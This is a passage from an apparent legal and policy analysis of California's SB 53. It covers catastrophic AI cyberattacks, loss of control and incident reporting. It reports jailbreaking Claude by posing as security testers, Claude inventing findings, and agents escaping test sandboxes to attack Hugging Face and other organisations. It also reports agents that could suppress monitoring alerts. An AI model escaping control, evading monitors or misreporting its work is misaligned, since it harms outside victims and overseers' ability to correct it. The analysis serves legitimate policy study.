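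Suppose an attacker wants to shut down a port. He asks a model which machine to attack next, runs the commands it suggests, pastes in the results and asks again, and after three weeks the cranes stop. Suppose instead that he gives an AI agent the port's web address on a Friday evening and leaves it to work unsupervised, and the cranes stop on Sunday. If the port loses $2 billion either way, only the second attack is on the definition's list of covered conduct. The first would not be covered even if the port lost $200 billion.

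The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified the list partly by models' ability to operate "with minimal or no human prompting", which lets them commit crimes in ways that earlier technologies could not. But a person can prompt a model very little and still oversee it closely, for example by typing one sentence and then watching every step, ready to shut it off. The committee also wrote that a large cyberattack once took the acumen of a skilled computer scientist. That concern applies to the three-week attack too, since the gang member may know nothing about computers. The committee's reasoning is therefore broader than the wording it was defending.

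### Whose oversight counts

The act doesn't specify whose oversight it means. It could be the attacker's, the developer's, or that of a company using the model in its own business.

The third listed behaviour, evading control, refers to the model's "frontier developer or user", but the second, on autonomous cyberattacks, does not specify whose oversight counts. The simplest reading of this difference is that anybody's oversight counts in the second, including a criminal's. This also fits the bill's history, because the September 2025 amendments removed attacks that a model merely assisted.

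"Oversight" and "supervision" usually mean watching over something to keep it within bounds, which a hacker who approves each stage of a break-in is not doing. On a protective reading, only oversight by somebody who would try to prevent the harm would count, so an attacker's approvals would not. One of the Legislature's findings slightly supports this reading because it lists "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers, and a model can enable hacking that a person directs.

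The protective reading would still leave out the three-week attack on the port, because the gang member ran the commands and the model did not "engage" in the attack. But it would cover nearly every attack by an agent working for a criminal, so the condition would matter mostly for accidents. That seems a lot to read into the word "meaningful". The head of a burglary crew also supervises a crime in the ordinary sense of the word. An attacker's oversight therefore probably counts, though a court that gave weight to the act's instruction on liberal construction could decide otherwise.

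If anybody's oversight counts, a developer might point to its own. A company whose staff review suspicious accounts every morning could argue that no model on its servers acts without human oversight, so none of them poses this kind of catastrophic risk. The argument is weak when the review comes after the damage. It also fits badly with the act's requirement that large developers describe how they mitigate catastrophic risks. Monitoring is an obvious mitigation, and if it removed the risk from the definition, the companies that monitored best would have no mitigation of this risk to describe. Automatic filters are not human oversight, and a developer cannot monitor a model that somebody has downloaded.

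### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented test of the condition is the campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The campaign took place before SB 53 took effect, so it is only a test case.

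The operators built a program that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. They got past the model's refusals by claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing defences. Claude then mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at peak rates of several operations per second.

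People chose the targets. They also approved the move from scouting to active exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and the final decision about which data to take. Anthropic gives two examples of how the time divided:

| Stage | Claude's work | Human operator's work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Extracting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

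At the midpoints of these ranges, a person spent about 4 or 5 minutes for every 100 minutes that Claude worked.

Anthropic's descriptions support both answers to the legal question. Its summary refers to intrusions "with minimal human oversight", while a later heading describes autonomous operations "with human supervision".

The argument for leaving the campaign outside the definition is that the operators spent their few minutes on the decisions that mattered. Claude waited for approval before exploiting a weakness, and the operator could refuse. The operators also had a practical reason to check Claude's work, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have credentials that didn't work. On this argument, even a few brief reviews count as human supervision if the work can't proceed without approval.

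The argument for including the campaign is that nobody could follow several operations per second, and that reading a model's own summary of four hours' work is weak supervision, particularly when the summary may be false. Operators also approved whole stages and left the steps within them to the model. Once an operator had authorised the collection of credentials, Claude decided which systems to try them on, and people became involved again only for particularly sensitive systems.

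Whether there was human oversight depends largely on how much of the conduct a court considers. People oversaw the campaign as a whole, but perhaps not the four hours in which Claude searched a network and tested its weaknesses, and those four hours might be a cyberattack in their own right. A court would more naturally look at the conduct that produced the harm. In an espionage case, that is the theft of the data, which an operator approved.

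The campaign probably falls outside the second behaviour if an attacker's oversight counts, but probably within it if only protective oversight counts. Anthropic's staff intervened only after detecting the activity, and then took ten days to map its extent. Either way, the campaign would probably not qualify as a catastrophic risk, because Anthropic reports no deaths and gives no estimate of losses.

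### Attacks with only a goal

Newer tools leave less room to argue that a human oversees the attack. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (November 2026) warned of a free program that turns a goal in ordinary language into commands for AI agents to execute. It needs "minimal human interaction beyond initial objective setting". Criminals have used it since at least August against organisations in many industries, and some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in less than three hours.

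Oversight ordinarily means paying attention while something is happening, and an attacker chooses the goal before the AI system acts. So an attack in which a person only sets the goal could well meet SB 53's condition that the conduct have no meaningful human oversight.

Many of these attacks may also fail another requirement, that the model meet the act's computing threshold. ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect it to an outside model of their choice. The FBI found that attackers mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which are cheap and had no visible guardrails when the request looked like security testing. If the chosen model is below the threshold, an attack with it would fall outside the main definition even with no human oversight. ARTEX also works with Claude and OpenAI's models, whose developers could not argue that their models are below the threshold.

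The oversight condition also has different effects before and after an attack. A developer assessing a new model can't know whether a future attacker will watch the screen. If the model is capable of running the attack alone, the developer has to assume that somebody will let it, so the condition removes little from the assessment. After an attack, the same condition can decide whether a catastrophic risk came to pass, and the answer may depend on whether a criminal pressed "approve" every hour. (Investigators may never find out.)

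The assessment leaves out models that make a skilled hacker much faster but still need one. In late 2025, Anthropic considered Claude's false claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A developer whose model had that weakness could have argued that it posed no risk of the second kind, even while it was helping spies break into government agencies. The act would not have required the developer's framework to cover that danger unless the model might also evade control.

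### What models can do alone

That argument is much harder to make for the strongest models of late 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far they get in an attack with no human help, using cyber ranges (simulated computer networks for practice attacks) and sets of shorter tasks.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, rates tasks by how long they would take a human expert. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts.

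That network had no active defences, so AISI built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports on one with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs.

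These tests are good evidence that a model can do what the second behaviour describes, but weaker evidence about the size of the harm. The models' goal was to obtain one administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, and nothing in the exercise corresponds to a billion dollars in damage. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were on watch, and a configuration error let the models start closer to the protected systems than AISI intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

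AISI also noted that a human steering the agent could improve its results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. SB 53 likewise leaves out cyberattacks that people carry out with a model's help, although the most damaging attacks in the next few years may well come from skilled people working with strong models. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes recent attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department as "AI-assisted", but assistance alone is not enough for a cyberattack to count under the act.

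In April 2026, AISI described attackers who "direct and provide network access to models" for autonomous attacks. In that usage, an attack can be autonomous even though a person directs it. If a court read "no meaningful human oversight" the same way, an attack would stay on the definition's list even if a person chose the target and provided network access.

### Crimes without a criminal mind

Conduct other than a cyberattack falls under the second behaviour only if it would be one of the four listed crimes had a human committed it. Those crimes require a mental state as well as conduct. Theft generally requires an intent to keep what one takes, and murder in California requires malice, which can be an intent to kill or a conscious disregard for human life.

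The better way to apply the clause is to suppose that a person did the same things in the same circumstances and ask what a jury would infer about that person's intent. Juries already have to infer intent because they can't observe it directly. If an agent opens accounts under false names, moves a pension fund's money into them and deletes the records, a jury would readily infer that a person who did this meant to steal. The alternative is to look for something in the model that corresponds to intent, such as a plan in its written reasoning. That would make the definition depend on a difficult question about what goes on inside models, and a developer could nearly always dispute the answer.

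This approach leaves out accidents. A clerk who sends a payment to the wrong account by mistake has not committed theft, so a model that makes the same mistake hasn't done anything on the list, even if the payment is $1.5 billion. A model that controls a hospital's oxygen supply and kills sixty patients through a miscalculation probably hasn't committed the equivalent of murder. The equivalent might be manslaughter, which legislators didn't list. The deaths would not count as the result of a catastrophic risk unless the model was also evading somebody's control.

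The definition is also harder to apply when the model has been deceived. GTG-1002's operators told Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. A human contractor who believed the same story might not be guilty of theft, because he thought the owner had agreed. A developer could therefore argue that its deceived model did nothing that would have been a crime if a human had done it. If that argument succeeded, thefts by models that are easier to fool would count less often under the definition.

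The cyberattack half of the clause avoids much of this, because the comparison with a human criminal applies only to the listed crimes. An intrusion that the network's owner never authorised looks like a cyberattack whatever the attacker told the model. But the word "attack" suggests some hostility, so a developer might argue that an agent that crashes a bank's systems through clumsy scanning has not attacked anyone. The same question arises more sharply with the agents that broke out of their tests in 2026, because they harmed outsiders while trying to do what somebody had asked.

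### Published flaws and borrowed tools

Many cyberattacks use flaws that security researchers have already published so that owners can repair their systems. Attackers look for owners who haven't done so. A developer might hope that the public-information exclusion covers a model that relies only on published flaws.

The exclusion for publicly available information will rarely matter in cyberattack cases. It doesn't extend to actions, and sending a published command to somebody's network is an action. If the model only explains a security flaw to a person who then exploits it, the exclusion might apply, but the developer hardly needs it because a person carried out the attack.

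The exclusion for publicly available information would help even less with an attack like the one in AISI's Zero Energy range. Help Net Security reports that the models developed new techniques, tested their own hypotheses with experiments and built or repaired their own tools, so some of what they did may have had no similar public source.

The exclusion for harm done with other software is no more promising. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on free, standard tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. Anthropic concluded that such capabilities increasingly come from the "orchestration of commodity resources". Claude supplied the orchestration, so the use of ordinary tools is a poor argument that the model made no material contribution.

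### What goes into the billion dollars

A cyberattack that does not kill or seriously injure more than 50 people meets the harm threshold only if it causes more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". The act defines property as "tangible or intangible", so a ruined turbine counts, and erased software and money stolen from a bank account presumably do too. The losses can be spread across multiple victims, and the definition does not limit them to California.

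Section 22757.16 provides that "loss of value of equity" is not damage to or loss of property. If a company's shares fall by $5 billion on the news of an attack, the loss doesn't count. The rule is sensible, since share prices move for many reasons and often recover. It is also narrow, and doesn't exclude the theft of the shares themselves, because the owner has then lost property and not merely value. Bonds and cryptocurrencies are not normally equity, so the rule doesn't exclude a fall in their price, although it is doubtful that a lower price alone is "damage" to them.

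Downtime is the larger problem, because the sales lost when an attack stops a factory for a month can exceed all the other losses. The act doesn't mention lost sales, and its wording favours excluding them, since a company that can't sell anything loses income it expected rather than property it had. There is a stronger case for counting repair costs, because the cost of repairing something is an ordinary measure of the damage to it. The cost of rebuilding erased systems should therefore count, but overtime for the press office probably shouldn't.

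The threshold may count some purely financial losses, because legislators would hardly have needed to exclude a fall in share values if the definition already excluded all such losses. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also described the threshold more broadly, as damage to "rights in money or property", though that phrase is probably left over from an earlier draft. However, the committee wrote that the equity amendment "clarifies" the definition, which suggests that legislators were removing a doubt. Lost sales probably do not count, but a cautious developer would not rely on that.

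An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. An agent releases a destructive program into the network of a shipping company, which pays a ransom and still loses its data:

| Loss | Amount | Count without lost sales | Count with lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransom | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Ruined computers | $150 million | $150 million | $150 million |
| Rebuilding software and data | $310 million | $310 million | $310 million |
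| Customers' spoiled goods | $80 million | $80 million | $80 million |
| Lost sales | $650 million | 0 | $650 million |
| Fall in share value | $3 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Total | $4.23 billion | $580 million | $1.23 billion |

Under the act, this attack exceeds the billion-dollar threshold by $230 million if lost sales count toward it and falls $420 million short if they don't, though a newspaper might call it a four-billion-dollar attack.

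Losses from stolen information are even harder to count. When a spy copies a secret design, the owner still has the file but has lost its secrecy. A trade secret is intangible property, and copying can destroy most of its value, so there is a fair argument that the loss counts. The loss would still be hard to value. For a listed company, the most convenient evidence would be the fall in its share price, but the equity rule excludes that fall as a loss in itself, and a developer would surely challenge it as evidence.

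### Real attacks against the threshold

If five of GTG-1002's targets suffered break-ins (Anthropic says only "a handful"), their losses would have to average more than $200 million to pass the billion-dollar threshold. A court might instead treat the break-ins as five separate incidents, and each would then have to pass the threshold by itself.

The FBI's alert describes two large ARTEX campaigns. In one, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Losses would have to average nearly $15,000 a person to reach a billion dollars, which is implausible unless the thieves also emptied accounts. In the other, attackers compromised customers of a cloud backup service and gained access to more than 2,250 organisations that depended on those customers. An average loss of about $445,000 per organisation would reach a billion dollars. That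 would be a large loss for a dentist's office, but not for a manufacturer that lost both its systems and its backups. Because the attackers came through one service, there is also a stronger argument for treating the campaign as a single incident than if they had broken into each organisation separately.

Data theft and espionage will usually fall short of the billion-dollar threshold, even when they seriously harm the victims. Destructive attacks that spread through a shared supplier and direct thefts of money are the most likely to meet it. An agent that took $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency from one exchange would meet the threshold without any dispute over the value of downtime or trade secrets.

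A cyberattack can also meet the threshold through deaths and injuries, which requires no calculation of property damage. An agent that shut down a regional hospital network or cut a city's power in a cold week could seriously injure more than 50 people while doing little damage to property. A developer that tests its model only for its ability to steal or destroy data would miss that risk.

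## Loss of control, and which events must be reported

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers an AI agent that breaks out of a test and into a stranger's network, even if it isn't working for an attacker. The third behaviour on the definition's list is a frontier model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The clause has no further conditions, so it applies even if the model does nothing that would be a crime, and whether or not a person was watching.

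The clause therefore covers some accidents that the rest of the list leaves out. Suppose an agent dosing chlorine at a water plant carries on after the operators order it to stop, because its original instructions were to finish the cycle, and seventy people are seriously injured. The accident involves no weapon or cyberattack, and the intent that assault requires would be hard to establish. But the agent disobeyed its user's order to stop, so the clause covers its behaviour.

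### What counts as evading control

"Evading" suggests more than a malfunction. A model that misunderstands a request hasn't evaded anyone. The model presumably has to get past something meant to control it, such as an order to stop, a blocked connection or a monitor.

It is less clear whether the model must be trying to escape control. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to do well on a test. OpenAI had switched off their safety filters and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment, to measure their hacking ability. OpenAI says they broke out and chose Hugging Face because it might hold the test answers. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

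Such agents seem to have evaded control even if, as a developer might argue, they were only overdoing their assignment. A prisoner who climbs the wall to run an errand, intending to return, has still evaded the guards. A test of motive would also be as hard to apply to a model as a test of criminal intent.

A harder case is a model that a criminal talks out of its restrictions and that then helps him in ways its developer has forbidden. It is more natural to say that the criminal evaded the developer's control and the model followed his instructions. If the model's compliance counted as evading control, almost any misuse by a clever user would qualify, and legislators would hardly have needed the separate condition that a cyberattack occur without meaningful human oversight.

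A criminal who uses a model is also a user, so the model can evade the criminal's control. If a gang tells an agent to lock one company's files for ransom, and the agent ignores the gang's instructions and locks the files of three hundred others, the gang's supervision no longer excludes the attack from the statute's list.

### Escape alone is not enough

The harm threshold of more than 50 victims or more than $1 billion in damage applies to evading control as it does to the other behaviours. If a model copies itself to a rented server and does nothing there for a month, it has evaded control about as completely as a model can, but no catastrophic risk has materialized.

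The threshold matters less when a developer assesses a model in advance, because the developer has to consider what an escaped model might do next. Suppose the developer estimates a 1 in 20 chance of an escape in the coming year, and a 1 in 500 chance that an escape leads to harm above the threshold. The combined risk is 1 in 10,000, which the developer might call immaterial. But if 80 escapes happened in a year, each with an independent 1 in 500 chance of causing such harm, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 15%.

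Records of harmless escapes are therefore some of the best evidence about this risk, but the state's access to them depends mainly on the definition of a different term, "critical safety incident".

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Under the text of the act in AGORA, a frontier developer must report four kinds of event to Cal OES. Two of them use the term "catastrophic risk" and two don't:

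| Kind of incident | Harm required | Uses "catastrophic risk"? | Do the three exclusions apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of or tampering with them | Any death or bodily injury | No | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control of a model | Any death or bodily injury | No | No |
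| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |

Weight theft and loss of control must be reported if they cause even a minor injury to one person. The exclusions only remove risks from the definition of catastrophic risk, so they don't apply to these events. If a thief stole a model's weights and used the model to get instructions for a toxic gas that burned one person's lungs, the developer would have to report the theft even if the same instructions were in a library.

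The developer could use that argument if the only possible ground for a report were harm from a catastrophic risk. If sixty people were seriously injured after a model on the developer's own servers gave out the recipe, the public-information exclusion might mean that no catastrophic risk had existed, and so no harm had come from one. So a theft that hurts one person can require a report when a much larger attack might not.

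If an agent escapes and erases $900 million worth of data, the developer doesn't have to report it unless someone is hurt or the incident involved qualifying deception. If the same escape destroyed no data but broke a technician's wrist, it would be reportable. This is a strange way to treat property damage, because agents mostly act on other software, and the first damage an escaped agent does will usually be to someone's files.

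The act defines neither "loss of control" nor "evading control". Loss of control seems broader, because it also includes cases where a model's off switch fails even though the model did nothing to get past it. The clause doesn't specify whose control it means, so a hospital's loss of control over a model it has licensed probably counts.

The causal wording differs too. Weight theft must result in death or injury, and a loss of control must be one "causing" death or injury, whereas catastrophic risk requires only a material contribution. A developer could argue that "causing" sets a higher bar. But California's ordinary causation test requires only a substantial factor, so a court might find little difference.

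### When a model deceives its developer

Deception is the only kind of critical safety incident that can require a report before anybody has suffered harm. It is also the most heavily qualified:

- The model must use deceptive techniques against its frontier developer. Deceiving a customer isn't enough.
- It must do so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
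- It must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The third condition is useful because researchers often try to provoke bad behaviour to study it, and having to report every success would discourage them. KQED describes an April 2026 test in which an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had to escape from a closed system and message the researcher who had set the challenge. It did so, then also found a way to the wider internet. If any of that involved deceiving Anthropic, the company could argue that the challenge invited the deception, though the argument is weaker for the steps that nobody asked for.

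KQED also reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running when its models got loose. That overstates the exception, which covers only deception in evaluations meant to elicit it. OpenAI was measuring hacking ability. If the July attack had injured one person, its origin in a test would not have excused OpenAI from reporting a loss of control.

The fourth condition brings in the whole definition of catastrophic risk, including its exclusions. Suppose a model hides from its developer's monitors that it is answering questions about toxic chemicals. If every answer is available in similar form in a textbook, the developer could argue that the answers posed no catastrophic risk, so the deception didn't increase that risk. This argument seems to overlook that a model that hides harmless answers might later hide dangerous ones. A developer that took the act's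 purposes seriously would consider both what the model hid and what the deception revealed about the model.

The baseline for "increased" is also unclear. It could be the risk before the deception or the risk as the developer had understood it. The word "demonstrates" slightly favours the second reading, since an event can demonstrate a danger that already existed.

### The broader list in the Labor Code

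SB 53's whistleblower provisions have their own list of four critical safety incidents, which covers foundation models of any size. In that list, weight theft or tampering also counts if it results in "damage to, or loss of, property", with no minimum amount. Almost any theft of secret weights could qualify, because they are valuable intangible property and lose much of their value once a rival has a copy.

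The broader list doesn't require developers to report anything more to Cal OES. It mainly affects who the law protects, because the whistleblower provisions cover employees whose work concerns these incidents. A security engineer who guards a small model's weights against theft is therefore covered, even if a theft would cause only financial loss. The engineer's disclosure must still meet the act's other conditions.

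Loss of control has no such addition. Even in the Labor Code, it counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

### Fifteen days and twenty-four hours

A frontier developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If an agent injures somebody on 1 March and the developer discovers this on 20 March, the report is due by 4 April. The 15 days don't begin when the developer should have noticed the incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time to report than one that watches its models closely.

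The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. Developers can choose whether to report incidents involving smaller foundation models.

If the developer learns that such an incident carries an "imminent risk" of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The authority does not have to be Cal OES. The act makes the 15-day rule "subject to" the 24-hour rule without explaining whether one notice can replace the other, so a careful company would give both.

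The 24-hour rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident, so it protects people less than it may seem to. Suppose an agent is out of control in a hospital's network and might soon disable the ventilators, but has not yet harmed anyone. Unless the agent deceived its developer in the way the act describes, this is not a critical safety incident, and the act requires no emergency notice. The event would become one when the first patient was injured. Other laws might require an earlier warning, and a responsible company would give one anyway.

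These reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so the public will learn little from them directly. From January 2027, Cal OES must publish anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. It may also pass individual reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. An event that a developer decided was not reportable won't be included in the published information unless somebody else reported it and Cal OES chose to review that report.

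### The incidents of 2026

Three sets of incidents in 2026 show how much can happen without triggering a duty to report. In the table, "probably not" refers only to SB 53's reporting duty and is based mainly on the absence of any known injury.

| Incident | Harm made public | Did it arise in a test? | Did SB 53 require a report? | Known notices to authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July | Intrusion into a company's systems; no known injuries | Yes, a test of hacking ability | Probably not | OpenAI says it contacted law enforcement and other government authorities |
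| Anthropic's models breach three organisations, disclosed in July | Intrusions; no known injuries | Yes, cybersecurity tests | Probably not | No known report to Cal OES |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian government health statistics portal, June | Access to non-public data; no known injuries | Bonta's complaint links it to OpenAI's testing and development | Probably not | No known report to Cal OES |

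The Hugging Face attack was the largest. California's Attorney General alleges that it lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports about 700 agents. Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test.

The attack appears to match two behaviours listed in the definition. The agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack that, by OpenAI's account, no human directed. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told KQED that people would probably call the same intrusion cyber-espionage if a foreign state had done it on purpose.

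The attack wasn't a reportable loss of control because it caused no death or injury, and no published damage figure comes near $1 billion. The only remaining ground for a report is deception. Getting out of a sandbox isn't necessarily deceptive, since agents can break out without misleading anyone. If the agents also disguised what they were doing from OpenAI's monitors, there would be a fair argument for a report, because an unplanned attack by hundreds of agents reveals a good deal about catastrophic risk.

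Anthropic's case was less clearly an evasion of control. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. If the mistake left real systems within reach of models that Anthropic had told to attack, the models may have been following their instructions against the wrong targets. The cyberattack clause would then fit better, but the harm would still be far too small to meet the definition of catastrophic risk.

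The target in the Australian case was a government system, which Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, described as a health statistics portal. IBTimes UK reports that the models accessed non-public data. Theft of health data can seriously harm the people it describes, but it isn't a bodily injury, and the loss would reach $1 billion only if each record were given an implausibly high value.

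A less dramatic discovery may come closest to meeting the deception clause. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta noted that OpenAI had reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents actually did this in ordinary work, nobody could attribute it to a test meant to provoke deception. Suppressing an alert so that staff believe nothing is wrong also looks deceptive. OpenAI could reply that it found a capability, not an attempt to deceive, or that the increase in risk wasn't material, though the second reply would be harder to defend after July.

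OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to Bonta's office, though IBTimes UK cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. But SB 53 would have required a report on any of them as a loss of control only if someone died or was injured. If each carried a 1 in 500 chance of catastrophe, the state could have missed a combined risk of about 15% without any developer breaking the reporting rule.

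### For and against an injury threshold

The injury threshold does help keep minor incidents out of the reports. Agents often do things their users didn't want, and if every such action counted as a loss of control, Cal OES could receive thousands of reports about deleted files and misdirected emails. Death or injury is also easy to recognise. Without the threshold, companies would have to decide how far an agent must stray from its user's wishes before control is lost.

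That explains why there should be some threshold, but it doesn't justify one based only on injury. Unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems is also fairly easy to recognise, and a threshold based on it would have covered all three incidents in the table. A report of an escape is most useful before anyone is hurt, and waiting for injuries fits badly with the Legislature's finding that reporting should alert authorities to "ongoing and emerging risks".

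Without a broader reporting duty, public knowledge depends on what companies choose to disclose and what their victims notice. When KQED wrote in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. KQED pointed out that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others doesn't mean they had none. The companies that disclose the most look the most dangerous, which discourages disclosure. Ziosi and colleagues argue that California must ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and state proposals would widen the duty. Senator Wiener told KQED that he still thinks the law is strong but that the work isn't finished.

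The incidents still matter for a large developer's framework and for the summaries it sends Cal OES, because the framework must cover the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use. After July, a developer could hardly treat an escape from a test as unforeseeable. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that he had worked at the company on what happens when models can hack through their own infrastructure to reach an objective. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

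So the state might learn about escapes through these summaries even if no single escape is reportable. But the summaries cover risk assessments, so a company could describe its overall risk accurately without mentioning a particular escape.

### The Attorney General's suit

Bonta filed his suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 against OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 unnamed defendants. The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code section 17200) and Civil Code section 3494, which lets public authorities act against a public nuisance. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53.

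SB 53 could still matter indirectly. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful", unfair and fraudulent business practices, and California courts have long let plaintiffs use it to enforce other statutes. Some of Bonta's allegations also resemble violations of SB 53's duties. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and its secure test environments, and broke its own internal policies. If those policies included its published frontier AI framework, breaking them could also violate SB 53.

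Bonta has good reasons to rely on the older laws, though. Under SB 53, he would have to show that a misleading statement was about catastrophic risk or its management, which would invite an argument over every condition in the definition. OpenAI could also raise the act's good-faith defence.

The remedies differ too. SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but its enforcement section doesn't provide for court orders to change how a company works. Bonta is asking the court for such an order, for OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both named companies, those penalties would total $400,000. That is a trivial amount for OpenAI, so an order to change its testing would probably matter far more.

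OpenAI denies stonewalling the investigation. According to Myrow, the company says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta's office says the company hasn't answered its detailed questions. Both claims could be true, since OpenAI could have given those briefings without answering the questions.

By late November, no court had ruled on the claims. On 22 November, Bonta repeated his accusations in his weekly newsletter, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case might lead a judge to order better monitoring, and that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, might produce a fuller account of what happened. Unless the parties settle first, discovery could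 reveal details of escapes that OpenAI had no duty to report under SB 53.

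## The exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government" (section 22757.11(c)(2)(B)), a phrase the act doesn't define. Suppose an AI agent, with nobody supervising it, shuts down a foreign port and does $2 billion of damage. A developer must consider in advance the risk of a criminal gang launching such an attack, but not the risk of the US Navy launching it under lawful orders.

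### What the clause removes

The exclusion covers only the federal government. A developer that sells its model to a California police department still has to consider the risks of that use. The same goes for sales to foreign governments, including allies, so a British cyber operation counts even if an American one against the same target doesn't. National Guard units normally answer to a state's governor, but the President can call them into federal service, so the same unit's use of the same model could fall outside the exclusion before the call-up and inside it afterward.

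A model that can help the Navy attack a port can usually help a gang do the same, so a developer that sells to both the government and the public has to assess that ability anyway. The exclusion matters more for a model that only the government receives. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department has used "Claude Gov", a version of Anthropic's models for national security work, since March 2025. By January 2026, the usage policy for that work allowed offensive cyber operations. The exclusion would let Anthropic leave the risks of lawful federal operations out of its framework, but Anthropic would still have to consider the risk that someone steals the model.

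Some duties still apply to a government-only model because they don't depend on the term "catastrophic risk". Giving an agency a new frontier model appears to count as deployment, since the agency is a third party. The developer would then have to publish the short transparency report. That report must include any "generally applicable" restrictions on use, but a policy written for a single customer might not be generally applicable.

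The whistleblower provisions contain the same exclusion. If an employee warns that a federal agency's lawful use of a model could kill hundreds of people, that danger doesn't qualify the employee for protection under SB 53, though California's general whistleblower law might still apply.

### What the Constitution already requires

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Courts have derived from this a rule called intergovernmental immunity, which bars states from regulating the federal government's own operations. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), for example, the US Supreme Court held that Maryland couldn't punish a Post Office driver for working without a state driving licence. If states could set conditions on federal work, a single legislature could obstruct a policy that Congress had adopted for the whole country.

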